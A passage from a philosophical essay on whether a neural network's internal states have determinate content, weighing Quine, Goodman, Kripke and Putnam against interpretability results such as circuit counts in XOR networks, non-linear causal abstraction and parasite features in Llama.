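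Heemskerk's advice to define contents in technical terms helps here, because a vague description is hard to refute. Almost any noun can count as having something to do with authority, but "a box on this square will later move right" is either correct or incorrect for each square in each game. Taufeeque and colleagues could use their account of states with such contents to improve the Sokoban network.

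A finding is also more likely to be a discovery if it goes against what the researchers expected. In Othello-GPT, for example, linear probes for "mine" and "yours" worked where those for black and white had done badly. If the content had come only from the observers, it is hard to see why the obvious human categories would have failed. The agents' success with pictures of noise was similarly surprising, because it counted against attributing to them the contents that the experimenters had hoped to teach them.

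The toy economy allows a prediction of the same kind. Holding currently pays 1, and the system sends A when demand is 5. Suppose holding starts to pay 2 and the system receives this information. A lending rate of 80 per cent now makes the two payoffs equal only when demand is 6, since 6 − 5 × 0.8 = 2. If A means the distribution at which nobody gains by switching, the system should start to send A when demand is 6. If it still sends A at 5, the signal is more likely to be about demand. Someone who had only matched signals with lending rates in old records would have no reason to expect one result over the other.

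## The objection that the evidence fits too many contents

Suppose the toy system passes the last test and, once holding pays 2, sends A when demand is 6. This counts against reading A as a report of demand. But A might still be a statement of how likely banks are to lend, advice to them to lend, or a forecast of a rise in the index. According to the underdetermination objection, which generalises from such cases, several incompatible attributions of content will fit all the evidence about a system, however much anyone collects, so no single one is correct.

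Even if the evidence fits many contents, it doesn't follow that none of them is the right one. Nobody will ever know how often Julius Caesar sneezed, but there is a right answer. The sceptic must also assume that there are no facts about content beyond what evidence could reveal. The philosopher W. V. Quine held a similar view about meaning. Someone who thinks that training fixes content need not accept this assumption, since training could fix the content even if somebody had deleted the training log.

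### Four arguments

In 1960 Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate a language that no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The word might mean *rabbit*, *undetached part of a rabbit* or *brief stage in the life of a rabbit*, because whenever one of these is present, so are the others. Pointing twice and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that one helps only if the linguist already knows which of the speaker's words means "same", and a different translation of that word would make the speaker's answers fit a different meaning of "gavagai".

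The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* calls this Quine's argument from below. His argument from above concerns whole theories. If two theories in physics fit all possible observations, a translator could interpret a foreign physicist as believing either. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares the linguist's position to that of engineers who want to know what a black-box algorithm refers to.

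Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things first examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and until that date arrives, every one has also been grue. The same observations therefore support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which disagree about emeralds first examined later. Similarly, all the tests of a duck detector so far fit both the content *duck* and the content *duck before 2040 and heron afterwards*.

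Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein illustrates the problem with addition. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, which gives the sum if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, she should have answered 5. Her past answers fit both meanings. What she would say in other cases does not settle the matter either, because people are disposed to make mistakes, and we cannot tell which answers are mistakes without knowing what she means.

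Kripke's problem can arise for a network even though its weights determine its output for every input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that judges whether two things are the same but gets one pair wrong. An algorithm for sameness fits the network almost perfectly, but an algorithm for *the same, or this particular pair* fits it perfectly, and on that description the network has made no mistake. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, one has to prefer the less accurate description, perhaps because it is simpler or because the larger system tends to correct the answer.

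Hilary Putnam's permutation argument applies to whole languages. Let π be any reshuffling of all the things there are. Reinterpret each name so that it refers to π(a) where it used to refer to a, and each predicate so that it applies to π(x) whenever it used to apply to x. Then, for every name and predicate,

a is in F if and only if π(a) is in π(F),

so every simple sentence keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence built from simple ones. Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, describes a close relative of this method as Quine's favourite argument for the view that evidence does not settle what words refer to.

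The four arguments leave different evidence untouched:

| Argument | Evidence that fits both readings | What could still separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Gavagai | Everything speakers say or would say | Nothing, in Quine's view |
| Grue | Every observation up to a date | Later observations |
| Quus | Every past answer, and every future one if some may be errors | A standard for what counts as an error |
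| Permutation | The truth value of every sentence in every situation | A limit on what words can refer to |

### Three readings of signal A

In the original market, a statement that 80 per cent of banks will lend, advice to lend, and a forecast that the index has a 70 per cent chance of rising all call for the same signal. Two changes to the market distinguish them, if the system receives information about each change and has learned to use such information.

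In the first case, suppose the index stops including companies that depend on bank loans, so that it rises in half of all rounds whatever the banks do. In the second, restore the old index and suppose a scandal frightens the banks, so that only 20 per cent of them lend, whatever signal they receive, although demand is still 5. Lending now pays 5 − 5 × 0.2 = 4 and holding pays 1, so the best advice is still to lend. But the index's chance of rising is only 0.2 × 5/6 + 0.8 × 1/6 = 0.3.

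| Market | If A states the lending rate | If A advises lending | If A forecasts the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, demand 5 | A | A | A |
| Index no longer depends on lending | A | A | B |
| Frightened banks | C | A | C |

The first change distinguishes the forecast reading from the other two, and the second does the same for the advice reading. If the system sent B in both cases, none of the three readings would be right.

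Someone could still modify whichever reading survives. Perhaps A states the lending rate until 2040 and forecasts the index after that, or states the lending rate only in markets with fewer than a million banks. A further test can rule out each of these readings, but there will always be others that no one has tested.

### A reading that no observation rules out

Putnam's method produces a rival reading that passes every test. On the ordinary reading, A means that banks choose lending with probability 0.8. The rival reading swaps the two strategies and replaces "choose" with "avoid", so A means that banks avoid holding with probability 0.8. Both claims are true in exactly the same markets. Intervening on the system does not distinguish the readings either. If an experimenter changes the system's internal estimate of the lending rate from 0.8 to 0.5, the system sends B, as both readings predict.

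With only two strategies, these look like two ways of stating the same fact, but the method also works for the eight plans in the two-round game. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to pair the plans one-to-one with each other or themselves, and all except the one that pairs every plan with itself produce a permuted reading. On such a reading, a signal that seems to be about one plan is about its partner, and represents the partner as paired with a plan that banks choose with a certain probability.

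The permuted readings are rivals only if a signal's content involves particular things, such as lending, as well as the circumstances in which the signal is correct. If content is just the set of those circumstances, the readings all attribute the same content. The assumption that content involves particular things seems optional for A, which has no part that refers to lending separately. It is harder to avoid for systems with reusable parts, such as Othello-GPT, which has states for individual squares.

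The content that Cappelen and Dever propose for the Economic AI has a less artificial problem. Suppose two populations of simulated agents always lend in the first round. In one, half the agents plan to copy the opponent's first move in the second round and half plan to do the opposite. In the other, half plan to lend in the second round and half plan to hold, whatever the opponent does first. Whether the opponent lends or holds first, 50 per cent of each population will lend in the second round. The two distributions over plans are very different, but no record of play can distinguish them, because each game shows an agent's reply to only one opening.

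In internal games, if the agents store their plans, an experimenter can tell the two populations apart by rewinding the simulation and running the same agent against the other opening. Agents in the first population will change their reply, and agents in the second will not. If the agents instead toss a coin when they reply, they have no plans, and neither distribution describes them better. A distribution over *sets* of strategies could avoid the problem by grouping the plans that play cannot distinguish, which may be one reason Cappelen and Dever chose that wording.

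### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted competing interpretations of a tiny network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three units, so they could try every possible part of it.

There are several ways to compute XOR in steps. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is on and whether at least one is off, and outputs 1 if both are true. Another checks whether only the first input is on and whether only the second is on, and outputs 1 if either is true. The steps have different contents:

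| Inputs | At least one on | At least one off | Only first on | Only second on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues tested these two algorithms by matching their steps to groups of units. They then replaced a group's activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm required. In the XOR network, 159 matches passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm. The researchers also worked in the opposite order, first finding circuits, the parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and then interpreting their units as logic gates. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

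These totals exaggerate the disagreement about content. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, but such explanations disagree about the vehicle and can agree about the content. The 159 matches, for example, involve only two algorithms. A network with spare capacity may also contain more than one working copy of the same calculation, so several circuits could be real. Some disagreement about content remains, though, because both algorithms passed. A unit that means *at least one input is on* should respond when two inputs are on, but a unit that means *only the first is on* should not.

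Larger networks can have far more interpretations. When the researchers increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. They also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that did their part of the task perfectly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the related point that one can usually match the same circuit to the same simpler model in more than one way.

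However, XOR is an unusually simple task because it has only four cases. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had significantly fewer readings, although the decline was no longer statistically significant after four gates.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

In these tests, the researchers matched each step of an algorithm to a fixed group of units. Information in a larger network is often spread over many units, so researchers usually transform the activations first and then match the steps to parts of the result. The more complicated the transformation they allow, the easier it is to find a match. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the transformation, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

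1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as sentences can.
2. No layer loses any information about the input.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.
5. The network gives the same answers as the algorithm.

The proof works because the transformation can compute the algorithm itself. By the second assumption, the activations identify the exact input, so the transformation can compute the value at each step of the algorithm. When the experimenter replaces one of these values, the transformation can compute the algorithm's new answer and, by the third assumption, produce activations that make the network give that answer. The match is therefore perfect even if the network itself does nothing like the algorithm.

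Sutter and colleagues also trained such transformations. Their language models read sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and had to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, which records the order of the names. With a sufficiently flexible transformation, models with random weights matched the algorithm in 100 per cent of interventions, although they could not do the task at all. The experiment goes further than the theorem here, because the theorem assumes that the network gives the right answers.

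Putnam argued in 1988 that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every computation of a certain simple kind. The rock's physical state changes slightly from moment to moment, so one can label its successive states with the successive states of any program. The usual reply, as with Searle's wall, is that the labels fit only what actually happened. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as an even stronger argument of this type, because its matches also give the right results for altered states. But the theorem is narrower than Putnam's argument, because it covers only algorithms with the same inputs and outputs as the network. It would allow any account of how a chess network chooses its moves, but not the claim that the network is running a tax program.

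### Simple transformations can mislead too

The obvious reply is to allow only simple transformations. Most researchers allow only linear ones, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the activations. Besides being convenient, this restriction picks out information that the next layer can easily use, since that layer also begins by taking weighted sums. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, the success of the linear transformations roughly followed the model's progress at the task during training, which gives the restriction some support.

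But the restriction can exclude real contents. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that learn to repeat a sequence of symbols and store each symbol's position in the overall size of that symbol's pattern of activity, which a linear transformation cannot isolate. The restriction also lets in false contents. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with an imaginary language model that uses singular verbs after singular subjects, whether the subject is a man or a woman. One of the model's activations records the subject's gender, but nothing later in the model uses that information.

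An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the first number is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and the second is −1 for a singular verb and 1 for a plural one. A sentence about one man gives (−2, −1), and a sentence about one woman gives (2, −1). The experimenter's transformation adds the two numbers, which gives −3 for the man and 1 for the woman. She has to add 2 to each of the man's numbers to give his sentence the woman's sum without changing the difference between the two numbers. This gives (0, 1), so the model produces a plural verb. It looks as if the model makes verbs plural after feminine subjects, which it never does.

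Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They found one in Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights that adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy. A natural hypothesis is that one of the model's states means *carry the one*. The sum 27 + 64 requires a carry, because 7 + 4 = 11, but 18 + 11 does not. Copying the "no carry" value from the second sum to the first should therefore change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Transformations that only rotate the space of activations could not produce this change consistently, but slightly more flexible linear transformations could.

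The researchers then removed the two dimensions that the transformation used. The model's accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12 per cent on average (± 0.13). The small extra loss may mean the dimensions contribute something, and language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. But if the model depended on these dimensions to carry the one, it should have got far more sums wrong without them. The researchers could also link the same information about carrying to changes in the answer by amounts other than ten, so the link with ten seems to have come from their training.

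It therefore matters how a researcher chose the direction she altered. Sutter and colleagues trained their transformation to produce the desired changes, so its success at producing them was weak evidence. The linear probes for Othello-GPT were trained only to read the board, so it was new evidence that altering the directions they found also changed the model's moves correctly. As Sutter and colleagues warn, a probe could by luck find a direction that has some unrelated effect on the output, but it would take a great deal of luck for such directions to produce the right set of legal moves on square after square.

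### New cases and harder tasks

Geiger and colleagues deny that a complicated match explains much, though they do not deny that it counts as implementing an algorithm in a minimal sense. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes are the same, whether two faces have the same expression, and whether the answers to those questions agree. If she has an internal state for *same expression* that works by comparing two things, we should expect her to still succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can already tell up from down. A match that works only for the shapes and faces in the experiment gives no reason to expect this.

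The flexible transformations fail a test of this kind. They worked on new sentences, but when Sutter and colleagues trained them on one set of names and tested them on an entirely different set, the match broke down. So the transformations had not picked out a general state for the order of names, even though they had matched the algorithm perfectly.

New cases also help with Goodman's problem, which has a close counterpart in language models. If two words always occur together in the same order in the training text, we cannot tell from the text which of them makes a difference to the next word. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) argues that models need a mechanism that favours simplicity in such cases, and that the design of neural networks provides one. An experimenter can find out what a particular network has learned by giving it each word alone.

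Goodman answered appeals to simplicity by pointing out that if our basic words were "grue" and "bleen", we would have to mention a date to define "green". This is a serious difficulty for people arguing about which language to use, but there is a fact about which of two rules takes more machinery in a given network. A network that receives a colour and a date needs extra weights to combine them before it can respond to grue, but needs only the colour to respond to green. A network whose sensors somehow detected grueness directly would need more machinery to respond to green. So simplicity can favour one reading for each system, but not necessarily the same one for all of them.

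Harder tasks could also reduce the number of readings. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that two networks which solve a hard enough task with no unnecessary units must resemble each other closely. If linear transformations relate the networks at two neighbouring layers, then in the earlier layer the share of individual units that match is at least

m / d,

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the number that the task forces any such network to use. If a task requires 90 units out of 100, at least 90 per cent of them must match. A second set of theorems shows that, under similar conditions, a linear match in the last layer spreads back through the earlier ones.

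This agrees with the finding that training on several logic gates leaves fewer readings, but ordinary networks have many unnecessary units, the source of the rival readings. Agreement between two networks also doesn't settle what their states are about. Even if KataGo and the transformer that shared its weakness had a state in common, that state could still mean either *alive* or something narrower.

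### Natural properties

Adding more cases cannot rule out a permuted reading, so some philosophers look for a limit on what a state can refer to. David Lewis proposed that some properties are more natural than others. Having a certain electric charge is very natural, being green is less so, and being grue is hardly natural at all. On his view, if two readings fit the evidence equally well, the one that uses more natural properties is correct.

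The philosopher J. R. G. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, offers a reason for this rule, which can otherwise look invented to get the right answer. Williams considers "twisted" interpretations of a person, Sally, which assign the wrong things to all her concepts so that the errors cancel out. On Williams's theory, the correct interpretation of Sally is the one on which she responds best to her reasons. Sally forms general beliefs because they explain what she has observed. Bizarre properties do not explain anything, so a twisted interpretation makes her reasoning worse and is therefore wrong.

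The philosopher Imogen Dickie objects with a story in which Sally sees red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do. In fact, a demon is hitting them on a whim. Redness explains nothing in this world, so it has no advantage over a twisted alternative, yet Sally can surely still think about the ball she is watching. Williams replies that Sally's belief is still justified because it is a good, though false, explanation of what she has seen, while an explanation using a twisted property would not even be a good one. On Williams's view, a property's advantage depends on whether it explains things in normal worlds, and Sally's world is abnormal.

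The reply works only if Sally has reasons and responds to them, so it works better for some machines than for others. In the version of the toy system that estimates demand, the step from demand to a lending rate makes sense. If its states were instead about the partners of demand and lending, it would be hard to see why anyone would make that calculation. The version that runs on a fixed timetable does no reasoning, so naturalness cannot decide what its signals mean. Williams similarly denies that a lookup table that copies a person's behaviour exactly has that person's beliefs.

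A theory of content can rule out some permuted readings in another way. Suppose a permutation pairs each bank with its licence number, so that A is about numbers. On a causal theory this reading is wrong, because the banks' behaviour causes the system to send A and their licence numbers do not. Putnam would reply that the word "cause" can also be reinterpreted. But the theory requires a causal connection between A and the banks, and whether that connection exists does not depend on how anyone interprets the sentence that states the requirement. The experiments do not show which theory of content is correct, so anyone who uses this reply needs other grounds for accepting a causal account.

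### Combining different kinds of evidence

If a rival reading passes one kind of test, another kind may still exclude it, as happened with Llama's supposed carry state.

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested whether relations among a network's units can reveal what each unit stands for. The networks classified handwritten digits, with one output unit for each digit. Lässig shuffled the output units, measured how similar their incoming weights were, and compared the resulting table with an average from five networks whose labels were known. Of the 3,628,800 ways to assign ten digits to ten units, the method picked the one that fit best.

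The method got every digit right for networks trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, but only 38 per cent right for networks trained without it. Guessing would get 10 per cent right. Both kinds of network classified digits about equally well, so this difference did not show in their ordinary behaviour. When Lässig used only two of the output units, the method did no better than chance, because similarity between two units is the same in both directions and so cannot be used to tell which is which.

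The swap of lending and holding depends on the same kind of symmetry. Considering more relations would break the symmetry, since lending pays less as more banks lend, while holding always pays the same. A reading that swaps the strategies but not their payoffs therefore fails. Putnam would swap the payoffs as well, so this does not refute him. Lässig's method likewise depends on other networks whose labels people already know. The method shows that relations can rule out nearly all the ways of relabelling one part of a system while everything else keeps its meaning, which is the problem researchers usually face.

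Agreement among the tests is weak evidence unless the tests are independent. If a researcher trains a transformation to pass one intervention and then tests it on similar ones, the second success adds little. A training record, a probe trained without the outputs, and another system's response to a change in the market could each have supported a different interpretation.

### Accepting some indeterminacy

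Perhaps content is partly indeterminate, for people as well as machines. Quine thought so, and he included our own words as well as foreign ones. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* argues that in one interesting sense indeterminacy is a matter of degree, and that the degree is probably not very high. The word "bald" has no exact boundary, but a man with a full head of hair is definitely not bald, because he falls outside the boundary wherever we draw it. Similarly, we could count an attribution of content as correct if it is true on every reading that fits the evidence, and as neither correct nor incorrect if those readings disagree.

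For an auditor of the toy market, this may be enough. Suppose the tests rule out every reading of A except the ordinary one and its permuted versions. If the system sends A when it should have sent C, A is wrong on all the remaining readings. On Cappelen and Dever's view, the point of content is to allow this kind of assessment. Readings that lead to the same assessments serve that purpose equally well, so their principle gives no reason to choose one of them. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar attitude to explanations, that having several does not matter as long as they can be used to predict and control the network's behaviour.

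This is harder to accept when the remaining readings lead to different assessments. In the case of the frightened banks, a system that sends A has either given good advice or made a false statement, depending on the reading. If its designers had never tested such a market and nothing in its training or internal processing distinguished the two readings, the auditor could not say whether it had made a mistake. She would have to find a relevant difference inside the system or admit that the question has no answer.

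### Whether alien content makes the problem worse

Quine's linguist will translate "gavagai" as "rabbit" because people everywhere seem to take more interest in whole animals than in their undetached parts. Someone interpreting the Economic AI cannot rely on such shared human interests. If its contents may be alien, preferring the reading most natural to a person assumes that they are not alien.

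Researchers can prefer simple readings without favoring human ones if they judge simplicity by what is simple for the system. A property that takes pages to describe in English could be a single direction in a network's activations. Researchers can partly measure this kind of simplicity by checking how easily later layers can use a state or how many examples the system needs to learn it. The results can go against human expectations, as they did with *mine* and *yours* in Othello-GPT.

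Appealing to alien content makes it easier to protect a bad hypothesis. When a network fails a test for the concept of a living group, someone can always say that it has a slightly different concept that people cannot express, and repeat this after the next test. Researchers can guard against this by writing down their predictions in advance, even if they can state the content only as a formula or a list of weights.

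The proposed distributions over strategies show how much the evidence can leave undetermined. In the five-round game, a distribution assigns a probability to each of more than two billion plans. Each measured frequency can fix at most one of these probabilities, so a million measurements would leave over two billion free to vary. If a short rule generates the whole distribution, as (d − 1)/5 does in the one-round market, a modest amount of evidence could support the rule. But people could then write the rule down, and the content would be less alien than it seemed. Without such a rule, it is hard to see how a finite set of games and market reactions could make an output mean exactly one of these distributions rather than another very close to it.
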